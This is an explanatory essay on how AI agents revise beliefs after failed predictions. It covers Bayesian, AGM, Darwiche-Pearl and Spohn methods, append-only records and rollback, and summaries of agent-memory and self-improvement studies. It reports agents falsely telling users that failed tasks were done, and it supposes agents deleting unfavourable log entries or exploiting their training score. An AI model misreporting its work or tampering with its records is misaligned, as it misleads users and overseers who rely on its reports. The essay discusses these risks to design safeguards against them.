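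The objection is weaker for an agent that makes predictions every day. It can often test an explanation within hours, and wrongly keeping T for another day does little harm. But the agent still has to decide how many failed explanations are too many, and Lakatos gives no number.

### Four failures and four excuses

Probabilities can supply one. Suppose the agent trusts the clock more than in the original example and gives T a probability of 0.98. On each of four days, it makes a prediction that depends on T and on one other belief, A₁ to A₄, each with probability 0.70. These could be beliefs about four files, each from a different supplier. The beliefs are independent, and T is either true on all four days or false on all four. All four predictions fail.

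| Failures so far | T, by probability | A₁, by probability | T, by a fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.70 | kept |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | kept |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.13 | kept |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.30 | kept |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.50 | kept |

The second column comes from applying Strevens's formula four times. The calculation is easier to follow with odds, the probability that T is true divided by the probability that it is false. Failure is certain if T is false and has a probability of 0.30 if T is true, so each failure multiplies the odds by 0.30, taking them from 49 to 14.7, 4.4, 1.3 and then 0.4.

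An agent that always ranks T above the others gives up A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ and never changes T. It has then accepted that four beliefs, each 70% likely to be true, were all false. The chance of this is 0.30⁴, or about 0.8%. T had a 2% chance of being false from the start, so a false T is the better explanation by a factor of about 2.5.

A₁ drops to 0.04 after the first failure, then recovers to 0.50 as later failures make T more doubtful. If the agent deleted A₁ on the first day, it probably threw away a belief it would later have had much less reason to doubt.

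#### Why the agent has to keep the earlier failures

After the first failure, A₁ is about 96% likely to be false. An agent with an 80% threshold for editing beliefs would mark A₁ as false and treat the failure as explained. It might then restore T to 0.98, which would be correct if a check had confirmed that A₁ was false. Without a check, this discards the small doubt about T that should have carried over to the next failure. If the agent does this each time, T is still at 0.98 after four failures.

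Storing the lowered probability of T prevents this, but the agent also needs a record of the failures to use later evidence, as with the single late report. If it learns after the fourth day that the first file was on time, T must be false, because the first prediction depended only on T and on that file being on time. If it learns instead that the first file was late, the first failure no longer counts against T, and the probability of T rises from 0.28 to 0.57.

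The calculation also assumes that each day's prediction relied on a different auxiliary belief. Suppose all four had relied on the same one, such as a belief about the log, also at 0.70. If that belief is false, it explains every failure, so T stays at 0.94 however many there are. A lasting fault can thus protect T much better than separate accidents. But one check of the log would test this explanation for all four days.

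#### Excuses that the agent invents afterwards

Suppose the agent checks the first file and finds it was on time. It could still keep T by supposing that a brief network fault stopped the job. If such faults stop one job in 1,000, the probability of T falls to about 0.05, because a fault is about twenty times less likely than a wrong clock. But if the agent decides, having just thought of the fault, that there was a 50% chance of one, the probability of T stays at 0.96.

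Gershman argues that even if people can keep inventing auxiliary beliefs, a new one matters only if it has an appreciable probability. This is correct for an ideal reasoner, but an agent built on a language model has to estimate that probability when it already knows which failure it needs to explain, and it can easily write a convincing story about a network fault. It would do better to base the estimate on how often such faults appear in the log. If it has no such data, it can divide the probability it had set aside in advance for unlisted causes among all the new auxiliary beliefs.

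### When resistance is reasonable

The resistance to contrary evidence that Gershman considers rational depends on two properties of a person's beliefs about possible causes:

- They are sparse, so only a few auxiliary beliefs have a high probability.
- They are nearly deterministic, so each one predicts either that an event will almost certainly happen or that it almost certainly won't.

After a surprising event, a person who protects a belief can discard every auxiliary belief that did not predict the event. The few auxiliary beliefs that remain explain it completely, but may look like excuses to someone else.

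Gershman cites experiments suggesting that people think this way. When researchers asked people to suggest rules that pick out numbers up to 1,000, such as "prime numbers", 83% of the rules covered a fifth of the range or less. Four-year-olds who saw a cause that worked only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than that it worked at random. People also revised a stereotype less when the exceptions to it were concentrated in a few individuals than when they were spread over many. Likewise, in the calculation above, four failures count for much less against T if a single auxiliary belief can explain them all.

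Gershman does not claim to have shown that people are rational. Wishful thinking could explain many of the same results. Gershman also says that strong expectations of this kind sometimes lead to "preposterous beliefs".

An agent should be careful relying on the second property. Suppose all four reports were about an hour late. A wrong time zone would always cause that delay, but a late file might cause it only half the time. Each failure then multiplies the odds on T by 0.15 instead of 0.30, and after four failures the probability of T is 0.02 instead of 0.28. An agent that recorded only "late" each time would have protected T for longer than the evidence justified.

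There may also be a practical reason to resist. *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality* (Papakonstantinou and Lagnado, 2025), a review of research on belief change, argues that people balance accuracy against coherence and the effort of thinking. Beliefs are connected, so changing one means changing others, and people tend to adjust minor beliefs before central ones. If the scheduling agent changes T, it has to recalculate every deadline, but changing its belief about one file affects only the jobs that use that file.

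This effort is a reason to want more evidence before editing T, but not a reason to raise T's confidence.

### Beliefs that keep the agent from learning

An agent can protect a false belief by explaining away the evidence against it, as in the cases so far, or by never collecting that evidence. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calls an online service, API X, several times and gets no response. It stores "API X failed" and stops using the service. The cause may have been a temporary limit on the number of requests, but the agent won't find out because it never tries again. Liao and colleagues call this self-reinforcing error.

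Neither the Bayesian rule nor a better ranking would help here, because no new evidence arrives unless the agent decides to look for it. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that API X has shut down permanently. A retry takes a minute, and if the API works, using it will save ten minutes on each of the next 100 jobs. The retry saves 100 minutes on average, so the agent should make it even though it will probably fail.

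The remedy that Liao and colleagues propose, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions with a confidence for each, such as "API X has shut down" and "API X is limiting requests". A new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation supports it with strength Δ, its confidence p becomes

p_new = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

This is called a noisy-OR rule. If an observation supports a competing conclusion, the system lowers p to 0.25. When the agent consults its memory, it sees up to four conclusions with their confidences.

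With p and Δ both at 0.7, three more timeouts raise "API X has shut down" to 0.91, 0.97 and then 0.99. The rule treats each timeout as separate evidence, although one brief outage could have caused all of them. One successful call then lowers the belief to 0.25. That drop suits API X, but it is the same however much evidence came before, so one misread observation could lower a well-supported belief just as much. Liao and colleagues say the numbers are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

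In their tests on simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 59.9% of the time using half of the available memories, compared with 54.0% for the best competing system and 22.4% without memory. On questions about long conversations, it averaged 42.4 with GPT-4o-mini, slightly above the 41.0 that the best competitor's developers had reported for their own system.

To find out what mattered, the researchers removed parts of it:

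| Version | Household tasks solved | Score on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| Alternatives kept, confidences hidden | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Only the likeliest conclusion kept | 28.7% | 22.6 |

On the household tasks, keeping the alternatives seems to have helped more than attaching numbers to them. The comparison with the last version may exaggerate the benefit, though, because that version did worse than some ordinary memory systems that also store single conclusions.

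These scores don't show whether BeliefMem prevents self-reinforcing error. In the household test, the researchers built the memory from expert examples beforehand, so the agent's own avoidance could not distort it. In a more relevant test, they chose 102 strongly held false memories and then supplied a mixture of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored single conclusions, and needed 4.75 updates on average. But the agent received the corrective observations without having to look for them. Seeing "API X is limiting requests" next to "API X has shut down" may encourage an agent to retry, but the system doesn't require it to.

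### When a failure looks like a success

An agent may also keep using a service that has changed without noticing that its requests no longer work. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small calendar, task list and mail program. Each had two versions that differed in one detail. One version of the calendar stored the people invited to a meeting under "attendees" and the other under "guests". If an agent used the old name, the calendar accepted the request, saved the meeting without participants, and returned the same message as for a correct request.

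Six language models each did a task on one version and then a similar task on either the same version or the other one. In a third condition, they did only the final task. The agents could always search the current documentation, but in some tests it was incomplete. For example, it might define priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 is highest.

With incomplete documentation, agents succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with out-of-date experience. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, and those with out-of-date experience in 26–49%. The 49% came from tests in which the tool description the agent had already received included the new field name.

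Experience made the agents stop checking. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before first changing the stored data, whether or not their experience was still valid. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the description but used it anyway, reasoning that "The tool accepted duration_minutes before." In tests where the final task relied on information from earlier ones, more out-of-date experience lowered success, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

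In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agents told the user that the task was done. If an agent counted these runs as successes, the counters and formulas meant to lower its confidence after a failure would instead raise its confidence in the outdated belief each time.

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies. Announcing that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation lowered it to 29% when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. The agents followed it on the earlier task and ignored it on the final one. Two other remedies did better:

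| Added to the user's request | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
| Read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Reading back the result works in both cases because it compares the outcome with the request, whether or not anyone documented the change. This check more than doubled the number of model calls. In another test, the researchers wrote the record of the earlier task themselves and included a step that read back the result. The agents copied this step 84% of the time, and 88% succeeded despite the change. An agent might therefore benefit from storing a check in each procedure it saves, although Xu and colleagues did not test this as a remedy.

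The services were artificial, with one change at a time, and the agents were simple. Several of the models were small, fast versions, so the strongest models of late 2026 may check more often. The rates could be different in practice. But the agents didn't check because the same call had worked before, and that reason applies to any service that changes without producing an error.

### Signs of shielding in a log

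An agent or its maintainer can look in the log for beliefs that are being shielded from revision, without first knowing which belief is false. The log needs to record each failed prediction, the beliefs behind it, the explanation the agent chose, and any check the agent made.

| What the log shows | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Several failures involve T, each with a different explanation, and no check has confirmed any of them | T may be the common cause |
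| The agent blames late files much more often than its confidence in them implies | Something else is causing some of the failures, or the confidence is too high |
| Explanations appear only after failures, and lead to no new prediction | The agent may be inventing excuses |
| The errors are all about the same size | One lasting fault is more likely than several accidents |
| The agent avoids a service because of a stored belief, and has not tried it since | The belief may be out of date |
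| The agent records successes without reading back the results | Some of them may be failures |

The agent can check whether it is shielding T by counting how many of the failures that involve T have another explanation it has confirmed. The total number of these failures is not a sign of shielding, because the agent uses the clock for every job. If 20 predictions failed last month and the agent found a late file behind 18 of them, it has little reason to suspect the clock. But if it assumed a late file all 20 times and checked only twice, it doesn't know whether the clock caused the other failures.

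The second sign is easy to calculate. With F at 0.70, files should be late on about 6 days in 20, give or take 2. If the agent has blamed a late file 15 times in the last 20 days, the arrival times will show whether the supplier has become less reliable or the agent has been blaming files that were on time.

An agent that reviews its beliefs only after a failure will miss the last two signs, because neither avoiding API X nor saving a meeting without guests produces a failure in the log. To find these cases, it has to search for beliefs it has long acted on without testing, and for results it has never read back.

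## Keeping revisions sound over many failures

An agent with a long-lived memory revises its beliefs many times, and each revision starts from the result of the last. AGM gives little guidance on such sequences, because it restricts what the agent may believe after a revision, but the agent also needs a new ranking for the next one. As Booth and Meyer (2011) explain in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, AGM settles which combinations of true and false come first in Grove's ranking after a revision, but leaves the rest open.

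The scheduling agent could therefore give up F after one late report, then rearrange its other beliefs at random and so give up J before T next time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more extreme agent that also satisfies the AGM postulates. Whenever new information contradicts its beliefs, it discards them all and keeps only the new information and what follows from it.

### Four postulates for repeated revision

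In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proposed four more postulates to keep an agent from responding improperly to a series of observations.

| Postulate | Condition | What the agent should believe at the end |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | q implies p | The same as if it had learned only q |
| C2 | q contradicts p | The same as if it had learned only q |
| C3 | Learning only q would have left it believing p | p |
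| C4 | Learning only q would not have made it believe that p is false | Not that p is false |

For example, if the agent hears that the file was late and then that it arrived at 3:40, C1 makes the earlier message redundant. If it hears that the file was late and then that it was on time, C2 requires it to rely on the later message. C3 and C4 prevent evidence for a belief from counting against that belief.

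Under the postulates, an agent that learns p keeps its ranking among the combinations in which p is true, and its ranking among those in which p is false. It may only move the p combinations up relative to the others.

The agent still has to decide how far to move the combinations in which p is true. Natural revision, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, moves only the closest of them to the top and leaves everything else in place. Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak introduced, puts all of them ahead of every combination in which p is false. These are the smallest and largest changes that the four postulates allow.

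### A late report and a message from the supplier

Suppose the agent again ranks its beliefs F < T < L < J, and the report is late. The table shows the order of five combinations, from most to least plausible, and leaves out those with two or more false beliefs.

| Before | After the late report, natural | After the late report, lexicographic |
|---|---|---|
| All four true | Only F false | Only F false |
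| Only F false | All four true | Only T false |
| Only T false | Only T false | Only L false |
| Only L false | Only L false | Only J false |
| Only J false | Only J false | All four true |

Both agents now believe the file was late. Then the supplier proves it arrived on time, which rules out "only F false", so each agent moves to its next combination. The agent using lexicographic revision concludes that the clock is wrong. This agrees with the earlier Bayesian calculation, in which the probability of T fell to 0.38 once the agent knew the file was on time.

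With natural revision, the agent concludes that all four beliefs are true and has forgotten that the prediction failed. It will make the same prediction tomorrow, and if the clock is wrong, the prediction will fail again and the agent may repeat the same two steps. This is a form of shielding, although the agent never made an excuse for T.

The four postulates allow this result. The supplier's message neither implies nor contradicts what the agent learned from the late report, so C1 and C2 don't apply. C3 and C4 don't apply either, because an agent that had heard only from the supplier would have kept all four beliefs.

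Darwiche and Pearl criticized natural revision with a different example, which Booth and Meyer retell. You see a strange animal that looks like a bird. As it comes closer, you see that it is red. An expert then tells you that it is not a bird. Under natural revision you stop believing that it is red, though the expert said nothing about its colour. Booth and Meyer prevent this with a stronger postulate, which says that if learning only q would have left p possible, then an agent that learns p and then q should believe p. But the scheduling agent needs more than this, because hearing only from the supplier would have led it to rule out a failure. Even with the stronger postulate, it may forget the late report.

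Lexicographic revision can also make an agent give up the wrong belief. In another of Booth and Meyer's examples, you see a distant animal that is clearly red. A local tells you that if it is red, it is a bird. When it comes closer, you see that it is not a bird. Lexicographic revision gives priority to the two newer pieces of information, so you must conclude that the animal was not red. It seems better to trust what you saw and doubt the local. Similarly, if a colleague gives a scheduling agent a bad rule of thumb, the agent could reject a start time that it had already read directly from the server.

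Each method gives all new information the same weight, which is very little under natural revision and as much as possible under lexicographic revision. Booth and Meyer suggest choosing the method according to the context. An agent could also give each piece of information its own weight, which requires numbers.

### Spohn's ranking functions

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed ranking functions in the 1980s. The agent gives each combination a whole number, its rank, that measures how strongly it disbelieves the combination. At least one combination has rank 0, which means that the agent doesn't disbelieve it at all. The other definitions follow from these ranks, written κ:

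- κ(A), the rank of a statement A, is the lowest rank of any combination in which A is true.
- The agent believes A if κ(not-A) is above 0.
- Its firmness in A is κ(not-A) − κ(A), which is negative if it believes that A is false.
- The conditional rank κ(B | A), its disbelief in B supposing A, is κ(A and B) − κ(A).

When the agent learns A, it also decides how firmly to accept it. With firmness n, it changes the rank of each combination w as follows:

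- If A is true in w, the new rank is κ(w) − κ(A).
- If A is false in w, the new rank is κ(w) − κ(not-A) + n.

The agent shifts every combination in which A is true by one amount and all the others by another. This keeps the order within each group, as Darwiche and Pearl require.

#### One update and its reversal

Suppose the agent holds F with firmness 1, T with firmness 2, L with firmness 3 and J with firmness 4. If several beliefs are false together, their firmness values add up. Because the agent could have misread the log, it accepts only with firmness 3 that the four are not all true. It then accepts with firmness 4 that the file was on time.

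| Combination | Before | After the late report | After the supplier's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four true | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Only F false | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Only T false | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only L false | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Only J false | 4 | 3 | 2 |

For the late report, the agent subtracts 1 from the rank of every combination that contains a false belief, because the lowest of these ranks was 1. It raises the rank of "all four true" from 0 to 3. Its firmness in each of T, L and J falls by 1, and it now believes with firmness 1 that F is false. After the supplier's message, it believes with firmness 1 that T is false.

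If the agent had accepted the late report with a firmness of only 1, "all four true" and "only T false" would have tied at 0 after the supplier's message, and the agent would have suspended judgement about the clock. So an agent that isn't sure it read the log correctly has a reason not to change the clock setting.

*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) compares six ways of updating such ranks. One always uses a firmness of 1. Another, which Camargo thinks best captures the idea behind AGM, puts every combination that contradicts the new information behind all those that fit it, as in lexicographic revision. In the scheduling example, the agent would suspend judgement about T under the first method and blame T under the second. Fixing the firmness in advance is simpler, but the agent then can't distinguish strong evidence from weak, which is also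 the weakness of Hindsight's fixed steps.

The agent can also undo an update. Suppose that before it hears from the supplier, it discovers that it had opened yesterday's log. It then accepts "all four true" again with firmness 1, as it did before the apparent failure. "All four true" drops from 3 to 0, and the other four combinations in the table each rise by 1, returning to their original values of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

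This no longer works if the agent discovers the mistake after the supplier's message. The same step would leave the agent's firmness in T at 1, although the supplier's message alone would have left it at 2. The agent should instead go back to the ranks it had before the false failure and reapply only the supplier's update. To do that, it needs a record of every update, in order.

#### Many failures

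Ranks also work better than a fixed ordering when failures accumulate. In the earlier example of four failures with four different excuses, an agent that always put T at the top of its ordering never gave it up. Suppose instead that the agent's firmness is 3 in T and 1 in each auxiliary belief, and that it accepts every failure without doubt. To keep T after four failures, it would have to take four auxiliary beliefs to be false, which has a total rank of 4, whereas taking T to be false has a rank of 3. Its firmness in T falls by 1 with each failure, reaching 0 after the third and −1 after the fourth, when it blames T. It then believes all four auxiliary beliefs again, each with its original firmness of 1.

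The agent still needs a way to determine its ranks. In *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, Spohn shows how to reconstruct them from the way an agent gives up one belief after another. The resulting ranks are unique except for the choice of unit, like a length that can be given in metres or feet. This gives the numbers a definite meaning, but the method only measures how firmly the agent holds its beliefs and can't determine how firmly it should hold them.

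Like an entrenchment ordering, ranks don't account for the way small doubts add up. They also conflict with another reasonable requirement, that a revision should leave unrelated beliefs alone. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis et al., 2019) shows that a postulate of this kind is inconsistent with Spohn's update. An agent can avoid some of the practical harm by keeping separate rankings for unrelated subjects, such as the server's clock and a customer's address.

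### When the revision rule is at fault

So far the agent has changed its beliefs but kept its revision rule. A series of failures can also be evidence against the rule. Suppose the agent has blamed late files for 20 failures, and later learns that the file was on time in 12 of them. The rule may assign too much blame to F. But the rule could be sound and the agent's confidence in F too low, or a bad clock could have recorded the wrong arrival times. Duhem's problem therefore applies to the revision rule as well as to the agent's beliefs.

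The agent needs a rule for deciding among these explanations. If it uses the rule under suspicion, it may fail to detect that the rule is bad. If it uses a different rule, it needs a reason to trust that one, and so on without end. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the same regress in *Hyperagents*, a study of programs that improve themselves. A designer can add a system that improves the agent, then another that improves that system, but each addition only moves the problem up a level.

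#### Judging a rule by its predictions

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski (2019) argues that an agent can't tell which parts of a complex strategy deserve credit without a model of how they produce results. But the agent also has to learn that model, which again requires deciding what deserves credit.

Demski thinks an agent can start with prediction, because when it predicts something and then sees what happens, it knows in which direction to change its prediction. When it acts and gets a poor result, it doesn't know which action was responsible or what would have happened if it had acted differently. This suggests a system with two levels, in which an "incorruptible" part learns only from the accuracy of its predictions and the agent uses that part to judge everything else.

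For belief revision, this helps more with judging rules than with choosing beliefs. A failed prediction still doesn't show whether T or F is at fault. But over many reports, the scheduling agent can compare two revision rules by how well the beliefs each one produces predict what happens next, without knowing the cause of every failure. The agent still has to decide which predictions count and how to score them, so the regress ends in a choice that the comparison can't justify.

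An early learning system shows why the judging part should be kept separate. In the 1970s John Holland began work on programs made of many small rules. A rule that produced a good result passed some of its reward back to the rules that had activated it. Some rules became parasites, which earned rewards by activating useful rules but contributed nothing themselves. A memory could do something similar if it influenced how the agent assigns blame. Suppose the agent stores the note "late reports are almost always due to late files" and reads it whenever it explains a failure. The agent will then blame files because of the note and count those explanations as evidence for it.

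Demski is not satisfied with two levels, and presents much of the argument as speculation. An agent has limited computing power, so it should concentrate on predicting things that matter, but if practical aims influence the protected part, they may also corrupt it. An agent that pursues accuracy in one part and good results in another also looks more like two agents than one.

#### Quine's answer

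On Quine's view, the revision rule is as open to revision as any belief. An agent can question any part of its beliefs and methods by relying on the others for the time being. This avoids an endless series of rules for judging other rules, but it doesn't guarantee progress. An agent whose rules and beliefs are all mistaken in the same direction could check each one against the others and approve them all.

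A simple restriction would make it harder for the agent to protect a favourite belief by changing its rule for revising beliefs. After a failure, the agent applies its current rule to that failure. If the failure makes it think the rule is wrong, it can propose a new one, but it has to test the new rule on other cases before adopting it.

### A small protected core

An agent can instead protect a few beliefs from revision altogether. In one such theory, David Makinson's screened revision, the agent rejects any information that contradicts its core beliefs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

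The best argument for a core is that the agent needs something stable to compare its rules against. If it can edit both a rule and the results by which it judges that rule, it can make any rule look good, even unintentionally. For example, an agent built on a language model might tidy its log by deleting failures that seem irrelevant but count against its current rule.

The argument against a core is that nobody will correct a mistake inside it. Suppose the core includes the statement that a job has succeeded whenever the server returns a success message. The calendar agents in the earlier tests received such messages for meetings saved without participants. An agent with this core would count those failures as successes, and its comparisons of rules would be wrong from then on.

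Both arguments seem right, which is a reason to protect procedures instead of facts. The core could require the agent never to alter past entries in its record, to test a new rule before using it, and to always be able to return to the old one. It wouldn't include statements about the world, such as T or the claim that the log is reliable. The people responsible for the agent should be able to change the core, but the agent itself should not.

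### Records, replays and rollback

An append-only record lets the agent add entries but not change or delete old ones. Each entry should contain the prediction, the beliefs and confidences behind it, the version of the revision rule, the outcome, and the result of any check. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the agent adds a correction that refers to it. The agent has to save the confidences before it learns the outcome, because afterwards it may overestimate how much it doubted the belief that failed. It needs the order of the entries to redo its updates when it discovers a mistake in an earlier one.

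When the agent gives up a belief, it keeps the entry but marks it as retired, notes why, and stops using it in predictions. It can then restore the belief if later evidence clears it, as with the four auxiliary beliefs in the example above. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* studies agents that give up a belief and later adopt it again, and connects the idea behind C2 with the recovery postulate. The agent here can be more selective than recovery requires, because it can restore F and then check each conclusion that depended on F. As in Kumiho, its ordinary searches should skip retired entries.

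**Replaying old cases.** Before the agent adopts a new rule, it should apply the old and new rules to the same past failures. Demski describes a method by Jürgen Schmidhuber that can go wrong because it compares rewards from different periods. Schmidhuber's agent compares its average reward since a change with its lifetime average, and undoes the change if the recent average is lower. If rewards fall steadily for some outside reason, every change looks harmful, and the agent can't learn anything. The scheduling agent would have this problem if its supplier became less punctual each month. A better rule adopted in June could still have a worse record than the old rule had in January.

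A replay can also mislead. Suppose the agent has 20 failures whose causes it has confirmed, and the old rule picked the right belief in 14 of them and the new rule in 15. If exactly one rule was right in five of these cases, the new rule was right in three and the old rule in two. A new rule that was no better than the old one would do at least that well half the time. The 20 cases may also be a biased sample. If the agent usually checked the file and seldom the clock, most of its confirmed causes will be late files, and a rule that always picks the belief about the file will look good. The agent should therefore check the other beliefs in a few randomly chosen failures, even when it thinks it knows the cause. It should also leave out of the replay any case that it used to come up with the new rule.

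**Rollback.** Some faults in a rule appear only in use, so the agent should save a copy of its rule and belief store before each change. It should also decide in advance how long the trial will last and what result would end it. Demski compares Schmidhuber's agent to someone who responds to a rough period with amnesia, because it returns to an earlier strategy and loses everything it has learned since. The scheduling agent can avoid this by undoing the new rule and the edits made under it, keeping the observations, and applying the old rule to everything it has seen since the change. The rollback program must be separate from anything the rule can edit, or a faulty rule could disable it.

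### HyperAgents

Zhang and colleagues built HyperAgents, a system that can rewrite the procedure by which it improves itself. Each hyperagent is a Python program containing a task agent, which carries out tasks, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The underlying language model doesn't change.

The system starts with an archive containing one simple hyperagent. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring programs that score well and have produced few working offspring. The parent writes a modified version of itself, which the system scores on a set of tasks and adds to the archive if it runs. A bad change therefore doesn't replace the version it came from.

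Zhang and colleagues ran this for 100 rounds on two kinds of task: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, which score a simulated robot's movements while it learns. The table gives median scores over five runs on tasks the agents had not seen.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| HyperAgents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
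| Same, but the meta agent can't change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Same, but each version replaces the last | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| An earlier system, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. There was no statistically significant difference between the new system and the earlier one, whose improvement procedure people had written for these tasks. But the new system did much worse when it lacked either an editable meta agent or an archive. To test the improved procedures on another task, the researchers transferred only the meta agents from these runs, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds to improve a program that grades mathematical proofs. The median score rose from 0 to 0.620, while the original meta agent achieved no median gain.

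Some of the improvements resemble the safeguards above. Without being told to, the hyperagents wrote code to record each version's scores and a memory to store their conclusions. In one run, a version judged papers with 61% accuracy and accepted 53% of them. Two versions later, accuracy had fallen to 52% and the acceptance rate had risen to 94%. The meta agent stored a note that the previous change had over-corrected, then rewrote the instructions with stricter grounds for rejection.

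This is a revision after a failure, and the diagnosis is plausible. But the meta agent changed the rejection criteria, the decision thresholds and the treatment of borderline papers at the same time. Even a better score for the next version would not have shown which change helped or whether the note was correct. HyperAgents can improve without this information because it selects whole programs by their scores. A program with a false note in its memory can stay in the archive as long as it scores well.

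The system also doesn't resolve the regress, since the hyperagents in the main experiments could not change how the system scored them or chose parents. Zhang and colleagues say that keeping these parts fixed makes the experiments more stable and safer. They report early experiments in which agents changed how parents were chosen, and would like future versions to change the evaluation too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on such systems, notes that the more open-ended they become, the harder it is to keep them improving without degenerating. The results so far support letting an agent rewrite its revision rule while something outside its control does the scoring, but they don't show what would happen if the agent also did the scoring.

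The researchers warn that an agent could learn to exploit the training score even with fixed scoring. They could detect some of this because they had separate test tasks with known answers. The scheduling agent has no such tasks unless it sets aside some of the failures whose causes it has confirmed.
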